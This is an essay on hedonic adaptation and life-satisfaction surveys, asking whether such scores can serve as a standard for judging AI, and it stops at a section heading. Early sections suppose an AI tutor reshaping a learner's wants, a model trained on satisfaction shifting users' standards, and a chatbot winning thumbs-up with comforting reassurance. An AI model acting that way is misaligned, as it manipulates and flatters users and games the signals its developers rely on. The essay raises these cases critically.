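# Hedonic adaptation and life satisfaction as a test of whether AI serves people well

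## What life-satisfaction scores are and why they are proposed as a standard for AI

Life satisfaction is a person's own overall rating of their life, usually a number from 0 to 10. Psychologists and economists have collected these ratings for decades, and most governments in rich countries now do too. By 2023 close to 90% of the countries in the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, asked about life satisfaction in national household surveys, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). After a lasting change in circumstances, good or bad, people's feelings and satisfaction tend to drift back towards their earlier level, which is called hedonic adaptation. How far they drift, and why, matters more now that researchers and standards bodies have proposed using wellbeing measures, including life satisfaction, to judge artificial intelligence. A steady score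 may hide a real loss if ratings recover whatever happens to people, but it is accurate if they recover because people have rebuilt their lives.

Life-satisfaction scores are proposed as a standard because an AI system can change what people want. Checking whether people get what they want from the system is a good test of whether it serves them only when those wants come from somewhere else. Suppose a woman wants to play the cello well enough to join an amateur orchestra, and she turns to an AI tutor. The tutor holds her interest more easily with generated music than with scales, and over a year it turns her into a contented listener who wants a new piece every evening and no longer wants to play. The tutor fully satisfies the wants she has now, but it failed to help her do what she originally wanted. Her original want doesn't automatically take priority, since people do give up the cello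 for good reasons. But counting satisfied wants can't settle whether the tutor served her well, because the tutor helped shape the wants it satisfied.

The case calls for an anchor, a standard for judging AI that the AI's own influence on people should not be able to move. Otherwise, the influence being judged could also change the standard. Some standards are hard to shift by talking to people, such as whether they are alive in ten years or can climb a flight of stairs. But each covers a small part of a life, and somebody has to decide which parts count. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI research should treat human flourishing as a technical target, and lists life satisfaction among its parts. It also warns of paternalism if a system carries hidden beliefs about the good life and pushes users towards a narrow set of values.

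Life satisfaction seems to avoid that danger, since the respondent decides how much the orchestra, the job and the marriage each count. It is also quick to collect. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) puts the question first in a set of three that takes about a minute. The measure also covers the whole of a life, and the OECD considers such measures well suited to picking up the combined effect of events in several domains. This is useful with a technology that might help people at work but make them lose sleep.

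Economists also like life-satisfaction scores because people give them after the event. What people want depends partly on what they expect to make them happy, and HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), which tells British officials how to count wellbeing when they assess a policy, notes that these expectations are often wrong. Respondents also don't have to say what caused their satisfaction. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) explains that analysts estimate effects from statistical relationships between satisfaction and people's situations, so the cellist would never have to say whether the tutor had been good for her.

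### The questions people answer

The OECD recommends the wording "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" The score is the number a respondent chooses from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". Statistical offices then report the average, the spread, and the share of people at 4 or below, whom they class as having low life satisfaction. Interviewers should ask the question early, and never straight after questions about health or money, which could influence the answer. The OECD deliberately uses the vague phrase "these days" because it wants a considered judgement rather than a passing mood.

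The Cantril ladder question does not contain the word "satisfied". The American psychologist Hadley Cantril introduced it in the 1960s, and the Gallup World Poll still uses it. Respondents picture a ladder with steps numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, up to 10, the best possible life for them, and say which step they are on now. Each respondent decides what those best and worst lives would be, so two people who answer 7 may have very different ones in mind.

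Ed Diener and three colleagues published a longer measure, the Satisfaction with Life Scale, in 1985. It consists of five statements: that in most ways the respondent's life is close to their ideal, that its conditions are excellent, that they are satisfied with it, that they have so far got the important things they want, and that they would change almost nothing if they could live it over. Respondents rate their agreement with each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the researcher adds up the ratings to get a total from 5 to 35, with 20 as the neutral point. The fourth statement refers to the respondent's wants, so the cellist can agree with it more strongly once she has stopped wanting the orchestra.

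Life satisfaction is distinct from affect, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a person feels at a given moment or over a day. Researchers group both, along with the sense that one's activities are worthwhile, under the name subjective wellbeing. The OECD measures affect by asking how happy, worried, calm and sad people felt yesterday, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (all of the time). Because any one person's yesterday may have been unusual, it reserves these questions for surveys of at least 2,000 people and preferably 5,000. One question can sum up how people evaluate their lives, but the OECD (2025) explains in the annex to its guidelines that no single question can do the same for affect, which consists of various positive and negative states.

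Life satisfaction can differ from affect, or how a person feels at the time, even in ordinary situations. A man nursing his dying father may have a wretched day and still rate his life an 8, because he thinks he is where he ought to be. HM Treasury gives the opposite example of a trip to the cinema, which makes people happy but probably won't change their life satisfaction score unless they are interviewed very soon afterwards. Much of what people do with AI, such as getting a recipe or having an email rewritten, is also too minor to change how they rate their lives, though a year of nightly conversations with an AI companion might. HM Treasury adds that life satisfaction scores are unlikely to reflect small changes in probability, such as a slight improvement in road safety. By the same reasoning, if an AI system slightly lowered everyone's chance of a missed diagnosis, the scores would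 hardly show the benefit.

### From a life to a number

A rating is the end of a chain. At the start are a person's circumstances: income, health, friends, the length of the journey to work. The person compares these with a standard, which may be their own past, the life they had planned or the neighbours' lives. HM Treasury describes the comparison in much the same way, as an assessment of how life measures up to aspirations, goals and the achievements of others. Out of the comparison comes a feeling or a judgement ("pretty good, considering"), and the person turns that into a number. In symbols, with c for circumstances and s for the standard,

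score = g(f(c, s)),

where f is the comparison that yields the judgement and g is the person's habit of turning judgements into numbers.

A nurse might rate her life satisfaction 6 one year and 7 the next. She may have moved to a ward with better shifts, which is a change in c. She may have stopped comparing herself with a sister who became a surgeon, which is a change in s. Or she may feel exactly as she did but now use 7 for what she used to call 6, a change in g that researchers call rescaling. The survey records only the two scores, not the reason for the difference. Her score can also change because of someone else's income. HM Treasury cites evidence that a rise in one person's income can lower the wellbeing of another whose income stays the same.

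This is the weak point in using satisfaction as an anchor. An AI that talks to the nurse every day has little power over the hospital's rota, but a good deal more over whom she compares herself with. A rise in her score isn't necessarily suspect, since giving up the comparison with her sister may have been the best thing she did all year. But we can't tell from the score alone whether her life has improved or her standard has dropped, and an AI could influence that standard directly.

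### How a score becomes an objective

British policy appraisal shows how an institution can turn life-satisfaction scores into something to maximise. HM Treasury counts benefits in wellbeing-adjusted life years (WELLBYs). One WELLBY is a one-point change on the 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. Its guidance values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. A briefing from the Centre for Economic Performance (CEP) at the London School of Economics gives £15,920 in 2024 prices. The £10,000 figure keeps the unit roughly in line with the value that officials already placed on a year of life in good health, according to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper*. The £16,000 figure is based on research into what people would pay for a change in life satisfaction.

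Suppose a randomised trial finds that a programme raises participants' life satisfaction by 0.2 points and that the gain lasts two years. Each participant gains 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 WELLBYs. At £13,000 per WELLBY, that is worth £5,200, before discounting the second year's gain. For 1,000 participants, the benefit is £5.2 million, which an official can compare with the programme's cost.

From there it is a short step to a rule for decisions. The chapter *Cost-effectiveness and policy choice* sets one out: approve a policy if

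Σ W(i,t)(1 − δ)^t ÷ Σ C(t)(1 − δ)^t > λ.

Here W(i,t) is the gain in wellbeing to person i in year t, C(t) is the net cost in that year, δ is the rate at which later years count for less, and λ is a cut-off that officials could find by trial and error. The upper sum runs over people and years, and the lower sum runs over years. Officials who once used satisfaction scores to learn how people were doing now rank policies by them. A policy that raises the scores at low cost ranks higher, whichever link of the chain it acts on.

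HM Treasury acknowledges that studies of this kind typically assume that a rise in life satisfaction from 3 to 4 is worth the same as a rise from 7 to 8, and that a point is worth the same to everybody. Its precautions mean that civil servants using the method optimise for life satisfaction only fairly weakly. Analysts need good evidence of cause and effect, preferably from randomised trials, and must allow for effects that fade as people adapt. Officials may not choose a project on its ratio of benefits to costs alone, a rule that HM Treasury repeats in the 2026 edition of its main manual.

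In May 2020 the IEEE, a professional engineering body that also writes technical standards, brought indicators of this kind to AI. It published IEEE 7010-2020, a recommended practice for assessing how autonomous and intelligent systems affect human wellbeing. Companies can choose whether to adopt it, and IEEE (2020) lists it as an active standard. *IEEE 7010* (2020), an article by members of the working group, describes five activities. A developer first asks users and other affected people about a product's likely effects; for classroom software that means pupils, teachers and parents. It then assembles a dashboard of indicators, collects data from users and a statistically similar population before and after release, uses the results to revise the product, and repeats the process. The indicators come from twelve domains, including health, work, community, affect and satisfaction with life.

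Satisfaction is one of twelve areas there, so a flat score could not by itself mask a decline in health. At publication, the working group's members had no case studies to report, so it was unclear how well the scheme works in practice. Some of its supporters wanted more than assessment. Laura Musikanski, who chaired the working group, has urged engineers to go beyond avoiding risk and optimise for wellbeing. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call for language models, the systems behind chatbots, that do so.

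### Study, check or target

Using life satisfaction to judge AI can mean assessing an assistant by people's scores or optimising it to raise them, and these uses place very different demands on the measure. In an assessment study, researchers give an assistant to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers, ask everyone the 0 to 10 question before and after, and compare the halves' scores. They don't change the assistant in response to the answers. If the score is a poor gauge, the researchers may miss a harm or report a benefit that isn't there, but other measurements from the same volunteers can expose the mistake.

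A company or a regulator can also use the score to monitor a system already in use, by surveying its users every few months and investigating when the average drops. IEEE 7010 is an example of this approach. Monitoring still creates some pressure to raise or maintain the score, because developers keep the updates that do so and drop the others. But people review each case and can ask why the score changed.

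Making the score a training target removes most of that scrutiny. Training adjusts a model automatically, in many small steps, towards whatever behaviour went with a higher reward. If the reward is users' later satisfaction, training can end up changing whichever link in the chain is easiest to move, without any engineer intending or noticing it. The model could then raise the nurse's score as effectively by changing her standard of comparison as by improving her shifts. The ratings are also hard to train on because they arrive weeks after a conversation and depend on everything else in a person's life, so they are weak evidence about any one reply. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem and observe that developers fall back on signals that are plentiful and immediate.

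The most familiar of those signals is the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply. It has little to do with life satisfaction, even if product teams call it user satisfaction, because the user judges a reply seconds after reading it and before acting on it. Much of the training of language models relies on similar judgements. Raters compare candidate replies, and the model learns to produce more of the kind they prefer. Anderson and colleagues grant that this works well where success is visible at once, as when code runs. They contrast it with a user who keeps asking a chatbot for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. The user approves each time the chatbot answers that the other person is probably just busy, and weeks pass without the user looking honestly at the situation. That user could give forty replies a thumbs-up and still rate their life satisfaction at 4.

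## How reported satisfaction recovers after a loss

In *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners, 22 ordinary people and 29 people paralyzed in accidents. The paper became the standard evidence that people get used to almost anything. The winners' average happiness was 4.00 on a five-point scale, not significantly higher than the ordinary people's 3.82, and they took less pleasure in everyday events. But the accident victims were less happy than either group, averaging 2.96.

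Many people who retold the study left out the last number. In a 2004 TED talk that has had millions of views, the Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert said that lottery winners and paraplegics were equally happy a year later. The Harvard Gazette's *Happiness is…* (2009) repeated the claim. Gilbert corrected it ten years after the talk, though he still called paraplegics only slightly less happy. *How happy is a paraplegic a year after losing the use of their legs?* (Collins, 2018) reproduces his note. But the paraplegics' average was 0.86 points below the ordinary people's on a five-point scale, and Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) point out in *Does Happiness Adapt?* that the difference is statistically significant.

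Even the correct averages can't show adaptation, because they come from a single moment. An average of 2.96 could come from a group that fell to 1.5 after the accident and partly recovered, or from one that fell to 2.96 and stayed there, which would mean no adaptation. We also don't know how happy the accident victims were beforehand. Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008), in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, suggest that people with such injuries may have been happier than average before them, since outgoing people are more likely to do the things that lead to spinal injuries. In that case, the accidents lowered their happiness by more than 0.86 points. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026) adds that the lottery prizes were modest and that nobody has replicated the study.

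The study drew on an idea from 1971, when Brickman and Donald Campbell described a "hedonic treadmill" on which people keep running and end up no happier. The idea was later called a "set point", by analogy with body weight. On this view, each person has a level of happiness that depends mostly on genes and personality, and returns to it after both good and bad events. According to *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, this view dominated the field until the 2000s. If its strong form were true, the satisfaction scores of people who lost their jobs to an AI system would recover whether or not they found work again.

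Some long-running surveys do support a weaker version. In *A demonstration of set-points for subjective wellbeing*, Cummins, Li and colleagues studied ten years of answers from 7,356 people and reported set points between 71 and 90 on a scale from 0 to 100. But they reached that range by repeatedly discarding answers that fell outside statistical limits, and the discarded answers may include the years after a serious loss. Their result is therefore good evidence that people have a usual range, but much weaker evidence that nothing can move them out of it.

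### Following the same people

Testing whether satisfaction recovers requires people's scores from before and after the loss. Household panels have both because they interview the same people every year. The German Socio-Economic Panel has asked its members since 1984 how satisfied they are with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10. When a member loses a husband or a job, their earlier answers are already on file.

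Clark and colleagues used twenty years of this panel, with more than 130,000 yearly answers. They picked out people whose situation changed between two interviews, for instance from employed to unemployed, and sorted the later interviews by how long the person had been out of work. Then they estimated this equation:

LS(i,t) = a(i) + b·X(i,t) + h0·U0(i,t) + h1·U1(i,t) + … + h5·U5(i,t) + e(i,t)

LS(i,t) is the life satisfaction of person i in year t. U0 is 1 if the person is in their first year of unemployment and 0 otherwise, U1 is defined the same way for the second year, and so on up to U5, which covers five years or more. Each coefficient h estimates how far people are from their usual score at that stage. X contains other things that affect satisfaction, such as age, health and income, which the equation holds constant, and e is whatever remains unexplained.

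The term a(i) is a fixed effect, a constant for each person that accounts for everything about them that doesn't change. It matters because unhappy people are more likely to become unemployed, so simply comparing people with and without jobs would overstate how much unemployment lowers satisfaction. With fixed effects, a man who usually answers 5 but answers 4 when out of work counts the same as a man who drops from 8 to 7.

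If people don't adapt, all the h coefficients are about equally negative. If they do, the later ones move towards zero, and a simple ratio measures how far:

degree of adaptation = 1 − (later effect ÷ first effect)

German women were 1.016 points below their usual score in the first year after a husband's death and 0.316 points below it in the second. They had therefore adapted by 69% by the second year (1 − 0.316 ÷ 1.016). By the third year the effect was 0.003 points, so adaptation was practically complete.

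The ratio makes sense only if the first effect is substantial. German men in their first year of divorce were 0.069 points below their usual score, and after five years or more they were 0.555 points above it, so the formula gives an absurd 904%. Most of the drop came earlier, as men's scores were already down by 0.489 points in the year before the divorce.

The table shows the German estimates alongside those from a British replication, *Back to Baseline in Britain* (Clark and Georgellis, 2012). The British panel uses a scale from 1 to 7, so the sizes of the two sets of estimates aren't directly comparable.

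| Loss | Germany, first year | Germany, five years or more | Britain, first year | Britain, five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, men | −0.76 | −0.52 | −0.35 | −1.00 |
| Unemployment, women | −0.53 | −0.15 | −0.28 | −0.20 (two years or more) |
| Widowhood, men | −1.02 | +0.31 | −0.40 | +0.03 |
| Widowhood, women | −1.02 | +0.32 | −0.56 | −0.08 |
| Divorce, men | −0.07 | +0.56 | −0.13 | +0.02 |
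| Divorce, women | −0.05 | +0.30 | −0.11 | +0.13 |

### Unemployment

Unemployment fits set-point theory worst. In *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004), Richard Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years. People who lost their jobs became much less satisfied, and on average they recovered only partly, even after they found work. People who had been unemployed before reacted as badly to a new spell as people who were unemployed for the first time.

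Clark and colleagues studied people who stay out of work. German men's satisfaction was 0.763 points lower in the first year of unemployment and 0.846 points lower in the fifth, so the gap grew by 11%. After five years or more the gap was 0.520 points, 32% smaller than in the first year, but with a margin of error of nearly plus or minus 0.4 points. German women seemed to recover after about four years, though the last estimate for them is based on only 33 yearly answers. British men out of work for five years or more were an estimated one point lower on a seven-point scale, but that estimate is based on at most 28 answers. So the evidence that people don't get used to unemployment is strong for the first two or three years and weak after that.

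It is less clear now than in 2004 that unemployment lowers people's satisfaction even after they return to work. Replication Index reports that later studies with better controls, including work by Lucas himself, did not find this lasting effect, and that satisfaction stays low during unemployment but largely recovers with a new job. This pattern supports life satisfaction as a measure because it shows scores tracking people's circumstances.

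Replication Index attributes most of the effect of unemployment on life satisfaction to money. In the 2017 German data, unemployed people were about 1 point less satisfied with their household income, and this accounted for most of the link between unemployment and life satisfaction. But people's satisfaction with their income can fall by more than the income itself. Clark and colleagues held household income constant and still found that unemployed German men were three quarters of a point less satisfied with their lives. Replacing the whole wage would therefore probably leave a good part of the drop in satisfaction.

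The same German data separate the effect of losing a job from the effect of being unemployed. A layoff lowered men's life satisfaction by 0.250 points in the first year, but by the third year the effect was no longer detectable. This estimate controls for whether people currently have work, so it measures the effect of the dismissal alone. People recover much less from unemployment while it continues.

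### Bereavement and divorce

In the German study, the death of a husband or wife causes the largest first-year drop in life satisfaction, about one point for both sexes, but the drop fades quickly. Widows in Britain took longer to recover. Their life satisfaction was down 0.555 points in the first year and still down 0.416 points in the third, a recovery of only 25%, before most of the gap closed. In both countries, the long-run effect is indistinguishable from zero or slightly positive.

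German widows who had lost their husbands at least five years earlier scored 0.317 points above their baseline, but this does not necessarily mean that bereavement eventually improved their lives. The German equation for the years after a death includes all the years before it in the baseline, even the last one, when women's scores were already 0.525 points down. Many of them were presumably nursing a dying husband that year. Including such years lowers the baseline, so an ordinary recovery can look like a gain.

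Clark and Georgellis, who both worked on the German study, acknowledge that it was a mistake to estimate the years before and after each event in separate equations and then plot the results on one graph, because zero meant something different in each half. For Britain they put all the years into a single equation, so that zero means a time with no such event in the past or in the next four years, and they still found the pattern of recovery.

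They also checked it against a second measure, a twelve-item questionnaire on topics such as sleep, strain and confidence. On this measure, widows recovered slightly less fully, with about 13% of the first-year effect remaining after five years or more. The agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the questionnaire asks people whether they feel worse "than usual". A widow who has been lonely for five years may truthfully answer that she is no lonelier than usual.

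Life satisfaction declines before divorce. British men were 0.516 points below their normal level between one and two years before divorce, 0.133 points below it in the first year afterwards, and back to normal soon after that. Researchers often describe the early drop as anticipation, but Clark and Georgellis note that unhappiness may instead lead to the divorce. Comparing these men's scores just before and just after divorce would suggest that it had done them good, which may be true for some of them.

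Part of the recovery also comes from new partners. Both studies classify people by marital status, so a divorced man living with a new partner still counts as divorced until he remarries. Replication Index found that 49% of divorced people and 18% of widowed people in the 2008 German data had a partner. Having a partner matters more than being married. Germans who had a partner throughout 2008 to 2016 averaged 7.27 in life satisfaction, and those who had none throughout averaged 6.70. People who had a partner in 2008 but none in 2012 or 2016 averaged 6.71, almost the same as those who had none throughout. They had recovered from the separation itself but were about half a point below people with partners.

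This also explains why the benefits of marriage fade completely in the German study, where men gained 0.305 points in their first year of marriage and had lost all of it by the third. Many couples had already lived together for years before the wedding. Replication Index cites an analysis in which married people's satisfaction fell back to its level from those years, which was still higher than when they were single. In a panel of Swiss households, the rise in satisfaction that came with marriage lasted relatively long. How much adaptation researchers find depends heavily on which earlier years they use as the baseline.

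### Disability

Researchers disagree most about disability, even when they use the same data. Oswald and Powdthavee studied British people whose disability kept them from working. Average satisfaction on the 1 to 7 scale was 5.28 for people without a disability, 4.69 for those who could still manage daily tasks such as climbing stairs and dressing, and 4.05 for those unable to do at least one of them. They then tested whether each person's score recovered with time spent disabled. They estimate that the moderately disabled group recovered about 50% of the initial loss and the severely disabled group about 30%, and they got similar results in German data.

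Lucas analysed the same British and German panels in 2007 and found essentially no adaptation to disability. Oswald and Powdthavee think the likely reason is statistical, though they admit they can't be certain. Their fixed-effects method compares each person only with themselves, while Lucas's also draws on differences between people. Another possible reason, given by Replication Index, is that many people in the panels became disabled in old age, as part of a decline that ended in death, and their scores stayed low because their health kept getting worse. More recent British data fit that explanation. Only the group that became disabled youngest adapted even partially, and that took three years or more. But in the Swiss panel, the losses from disability were relatively long-lasting even after allowing for the normal effects of ageing.

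Time alone doesn't seem to restore satisfaction after a loss. Replication Index describes a 2014 study by Kathleen Bogart of people with impaired mobility, in which those born with their disability were more satisfied than those who acquired it later. How long people had lived with the disability made no such difference, and those who acquired one had not caught up even decades later. Someone who has never walked has built their hopes around a life without walking, while a person who loses the ability at 40 has to rebuild hopes formed over 40 years and may never fully manage it.

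Courts could have a practical use for these estimates, because they award damages for disability. In a simplified version of Oswald and Powdthavee's model, a working person's wellbeing is v(y), where y is their income, and a disabled person's is v(z + c) − D, where z is their benefits, c is the compensation and D is the unhappiness that the disability causes. A court that wants to restore the original level of wellbeing sets c so that

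v(z + c) = v(y) + D.

As the person adapts, D shrinks, and so does the compensation. Someone who coped well would receive less than another person with the same injury, even though neither can climb the stairs. A developer that judged an AI system's harms by its users' satisfaction would likewise discount any harm the users had adapted to.

### What an average recovery can hide

If ten people each lose one point of life satisfaction after a bereavement, and five recover completely while five don't recover at all, the true degree of adaptation is 50%. But if the five who didn't recover stop answering the survey, the measured later effect falls to zero and the formula gives 100%. Clark and colleagues did not try to correct for this, and say they can only guess how people who left the panel fared.

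Something similar can happen among people who stay in the panel, since the estimates for long unemployment include only those who remain unemployed. Fixed effects account for some people always being gloomier than others, but not for differences in how people recover. If the people who hate unemployment most also find work fastest, those still unemployed may be people whose satisfaction was never going to change much in either direction.

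People who suffer a loss may also have differed from everyone else beforehand. *Do stressful life events impact long-term well-being?* compared the satisfaction of people who had lost a job with that of similar people who had not, in 2018 and again in 2019. Those who had lost a job were less satisfied, and the gap did not change significantly between the two years. The gap could be a lasting effect of the job loss or an earlier difference that the matching missed, and two measurements aren't enough to tell which. A paper from July 2026, *Buffering Effects of Physical Activity on Negative Life Events–Life Satisfaction Dynamics*, describes a loop in which low satisfaction makes events such as job loss and divorce more likely, and these events lower satisfaction further, perhaps permanently.

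An average also can't show who recovers. In one large sample, almost 9% of people's scores changed by 3 points or more on a ten-point scale between the first and last five years of a 17-year period, which is hard to reconcile with everybody having a fixed set point. Researchers have had little success predicting who these people will be. Replication Index finds no robust evidence that personality affects how much unemployment lowers satisfaction, and newer studies don't confirm an old finding that men suffer more from it than women. *Resilience of self-reported life satisfaction* (Kubiszewski, Zakariyya and colleagues, 2020) examined 12,643 Australians and treated people whose scores varied little from year to year as resilient. But a person's score can be steady because they recover quickly or because they have had nothing to recover from.

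### Failing to foresee recovery

Gilbert used the lottery study to argue that people are bad at predicting what will make them happy, and this claim has held up better than his account of the data. The German panel used to ask people how satisfied they were and how satisfied they expected to be in five years. *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2017) compared the forecasts people gave in their first interview after a major event with their actual answers five years later.

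Newly widowed people underestimated their future life satisfaction by 0.634 points on the 0 to 10 scale. People who had just become unemployed or disabled also underestimated theirs, while newly married people overestimated it. For separation and divorce, the results depended on whom the researchers included. The panel's question was about life in general and did not mention the event. This is a strength, because asking a widow how widowhood will affect her could itself make her exaggerate its importance.

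A widow might underestimate her future satisfaction because she doesn't expect to meet anyone new. Odermatt and Stutzer therefore repeated the comparison with people who were still widowed or still disabled five years later, and found errors of similar size. At least some of the mistake seems to be a failure to foresee adaptation, possibly because the loss fills people's thoughts at the time and they don't realise how much less they will think about it later. Some new widows may also feel it is improper to tell an interviewer they expect to be happier soon.

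These results support HM Treasury's doubts about how well people predict their own happiness. But calling the forecast an error assumes that the later score is accurate. If a widow predicts a 5 and reports a 7 five years later, she may have misjudged how her life would go. Or she may have predicted it fairly well but come to expect less from life, in which case the 5 describes her loss better than the 7.

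### Which losses fade

On average, reported satisfaction recovers within a few years of a bereavement, and after a dismissal it recovers once the person has another job. It also recovers after divorce, though many divorced people have new partners, and those who remain alone stay less satisfied than couples. It mostly doesn't recover while unemployment continues, or after severe disability or the birth of a child with a serious lifelong condition. Replication Index cites research in which mothers of children with Down syndrome had lastingly lower satisfaction, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, while the distress of mothers whose babies had a cleft lip, which surgeons can repair, was temporary.

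Replication Index explains the pattern by whether a loss keeps disrupting daily life. Satisfaction scores stay lower when a loss keeps people from doing what they want, and tend to recover when people can repair the loss or work around it. This fits most of the evidence, but widowhood is harder to explain, since widowed people also live with an empty house every day. The score therefore detects some harms better than others. If an AI system put people out of work and they stayed out, a survey three years later would probably still detect the harm, but it might find almost nothing if the system had helped to break up their marriages.

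## How people in lasting poverty and restriction report their lives

Researchers can measure how far a widow's life satisfaction falls and how much it recovers by comparing it with her score from before her husband's death. A man who has slept on the same railway platform since childhood has had no better period to compare with, so researchers can only compare his answer with other people's. If he reports high satisfaction, his answer is hard to interpret. His life may contain good things that an outsider misses, such as a close family. Or he may judge it by a standard he formed on the platform, which would make his satisfaction weak evidence of how well he lives.

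### The poorest people in Calcutta

*Making the Best of a Bad Situation* (2001), by the psychologists Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener, reports a study of 83 people in Calcutta who lived in slum housing, worked in brothels or slept on the streets. Interviewers asked them about their lives as a whole, particular parts of their lives, and good and bad events they remembered. Their overall satisfaction was slightly below neutral, but they were satisfied with most of the particular parts. Biswas-Diener and Diener concluded that the interviewees were less satisfied than better-off groups, but more satisfied than one might expect.

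Martin Seligman's book *Authentic Happiness*, as quoted in the Bakadesuyo blog post *Would you be happier homeless in Fresno, California or homeless in Calcutta* (2012), reports that the group averaged 1.93 on a scale from 1 to 3, while students at Calcutta University averaged 2.43. That gap is a quarter of the scale, which would be 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, more than twice the drop that Germans report in the first year after being widowed. This conversion is crude, and the students differed in more than money, but "slightly below neutral" still makes the difference sound smaller than it was.

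The group's average satisfaction was 2.56 for their morality, 2.55 for food, 2.50 for family and 2.40 for friends. Income was lowest, at 2.12. They rated their lives as a whole lower than any of these parts, so a survey of only the parts would have suggested that they were contented. The list may have left out what troubled them most. They may also have used different standards, comparing today's meal with yesterday's but their whole lives with those of passers-by.

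Results for groups like these also depend heavily on who takes part. Diener and Seligman (2004) put Calcutta's slum dwellers at 4.6 and its homeless pavement dwellers at 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, in a table reproduced in Common Dreams' *Life Satisfaction for Various Groups* (2011). Students from 47 countries averaged 4.9. But *The Subjective Well-Being of the Homeless, and Lessons for Happiness* (Biswas-Diener and Diener, 2006) reports that another group of 67 pavement dwellers averaged 22.2 out of 35 on the five-statement Satisfaction with Life Scale, or about 4.4 per statement.

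The change of questionnaire probably doesn't explain the difference, because homeless people in Fresno, California, scored 2.9 in the table and 2.8 per statement in 2006. A research assistant recruited the 67 people by word of mouth at one railway platform and on one footpath near a hospital, so a sample from other places might have had a different average.

The 2006 study compared the Calcutta group with 78 homeless people in Fresno and 41 residents of a self-governing tent camp in Portland, Oregon.

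| | Calcutta | Portland | Fresno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly income, including benefits | $24 | $270 | $358 |
| Life satisfaction (5 to 35, neutral 20) | 22.2 | 17.3 | 14.1 |
| Satisfaction with income (1 to 7) | 3.75 | 2.41 | 2.68 |
| Satisfaction with food (1 to 7) | 5.37 | 4.41 | 4.99 |
| Satisfaction with family (1 to 7) | 5.93 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
| Satisfaction with health (1 to 7) | 3.33 | 4.63 | 4.62 |
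| Joy in the past month (1 to 7) | 4.08 | 3.95 | 4.22 |
| Sadness in the past month (1 to 7) | 4.48 | 3.54 | 4.06 |

The Calcutta group was more satisfied with its income than the Fresno group, though that income was only about a fifteenth as large. Biswas-Diener and Diener take this as a sign of how much people's standards matter. The ratings for food are more ambiguous. People may have expected so little that any meal pleased them, or they may have enjoyed the food because they were hungry.

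Low standards explain the high ratings for family less well. Homelessness in Calcutta often results from a shortage of work, and families tend to stay together on the pavement, while homeless Americans are often estranged from their partners and children. In Calcutta, people who shared their space with more people were more satisfied with their lives (a correlation of 0.37). The high ratings therefore probably reflect, in part, something good that income doesn't measure.

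But the pavement dwellers' feelings were worse than their ratings suggest. They felt sadness and worry more often than joy, whereas most groups that psychologists study report far more pleasant feelings than unpleasant ones. They were also less satisfied with their health than the Americans, so they hadn't simply learned to say they were satisfied with everything. A ranking of the three groups by life satisfaction alone would have put the pavement dwellers first, even though they had the least money, rated their health worst and felt the most sadness.

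The psychologist Keith Cox repeated the 2001 study in Nicaragua with sex workers, people living on a city rubbish dump, and other poor people in towns and villages. Cox also found the marginalised urban groups were slightly dissatisfied with their lives. In a model that included personality and ties to the community, only income and social support significantly predicted satisfaction, so differences in income still mattered among people with very little money.

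### Small societies with little cash

*High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) found much higher scores. It surveyed 2,966 people from Indigenous and local communities at 19 sites worldwide, including some in Ghana, Nepal, Madagascar and Chile. Only 64% of the households had any cash income, according to Neuroscience News. Life satisfaction averaged 6.8 out of 10. The lowest site average was 5.1, and four sites averaged more than 8, which is typical of Scandinavia. Big Think adds that most sites had estimated incomes of less than $1,000 per person a year, while countries with similar life satisfaction usually have a GDP per person above $40,000.

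These results show that people can be satisfied with little money, but not that they can be satisfied while deprived. A family that grows its own food and owns its house and land can live on very little cash. According to Optimist Daily, Galbraith thinks the communities have limited resources but don't lack essentials. If so, their satisfaction needs no special explanation, and cash income is a poor guide to how they live. The researchers also recorded what each household owned, and those values are in the replication data from LICCI, the climate research project behind the survey. To tell whether people were deprived, one would also want to know how many children die young at each site, how often families go hungry and how far away the nearest clinic is.

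Life satisfaction differed by about three points between communities with similarly little money, far more than most of the losses in the German panel. Barrington-Leigh's explanation, quoted by McGill University, is that relationships with other people and living things powerfully affect how we see our lives. The sites may well differ in these relationships, but people in different cultures may also answer the life satisfaction question differently.

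Biswas-Diener (2018) has doubts about such comparisons. People set the top and bottom of the Cantril ladder for themselves, so *The Subjective Well-Being of Small Societies* suggests asking them to describe the best and worst lives they have in mind. If a villager's best possible life is a good harvest and healthy children, her 8 may be accurate but give little indication of whether she would want schooling or a hospital if she could have them.

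His own study of the Amish, a Christian group in North America that rejects much modern technology, concerns restriction more than poverty. The Amish keep a close watch on one another and may shun those who break the rules. The 52 people he studied in Illinois averaged only 4.4 for life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7, although one might expect a community that limits what its members want to make them very satisfied. Students in 30 of the 31 countries in an earlier study scored higher. The Amish were very satisfied with their friends (6.1) and family (5.9), but much less so with themselves (4.2). Some wanted more than the rules allowed. One man used his workplace telephone to listen to recorded world news, and a woman had secretly flown on an aeroplane.

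Other Amish people gave higher scores. In Diener and Seligman's table, a group in Pennsylvania averaged 5.8, the same as the richest Americans. Unlike most restricted people, though, the Amish join the church as adults and so have in principle chosen their restrictions. We can therefore infer little from their satisfaction about people who had no choice.

### Widows in 1944 and women in Gorakhpur today

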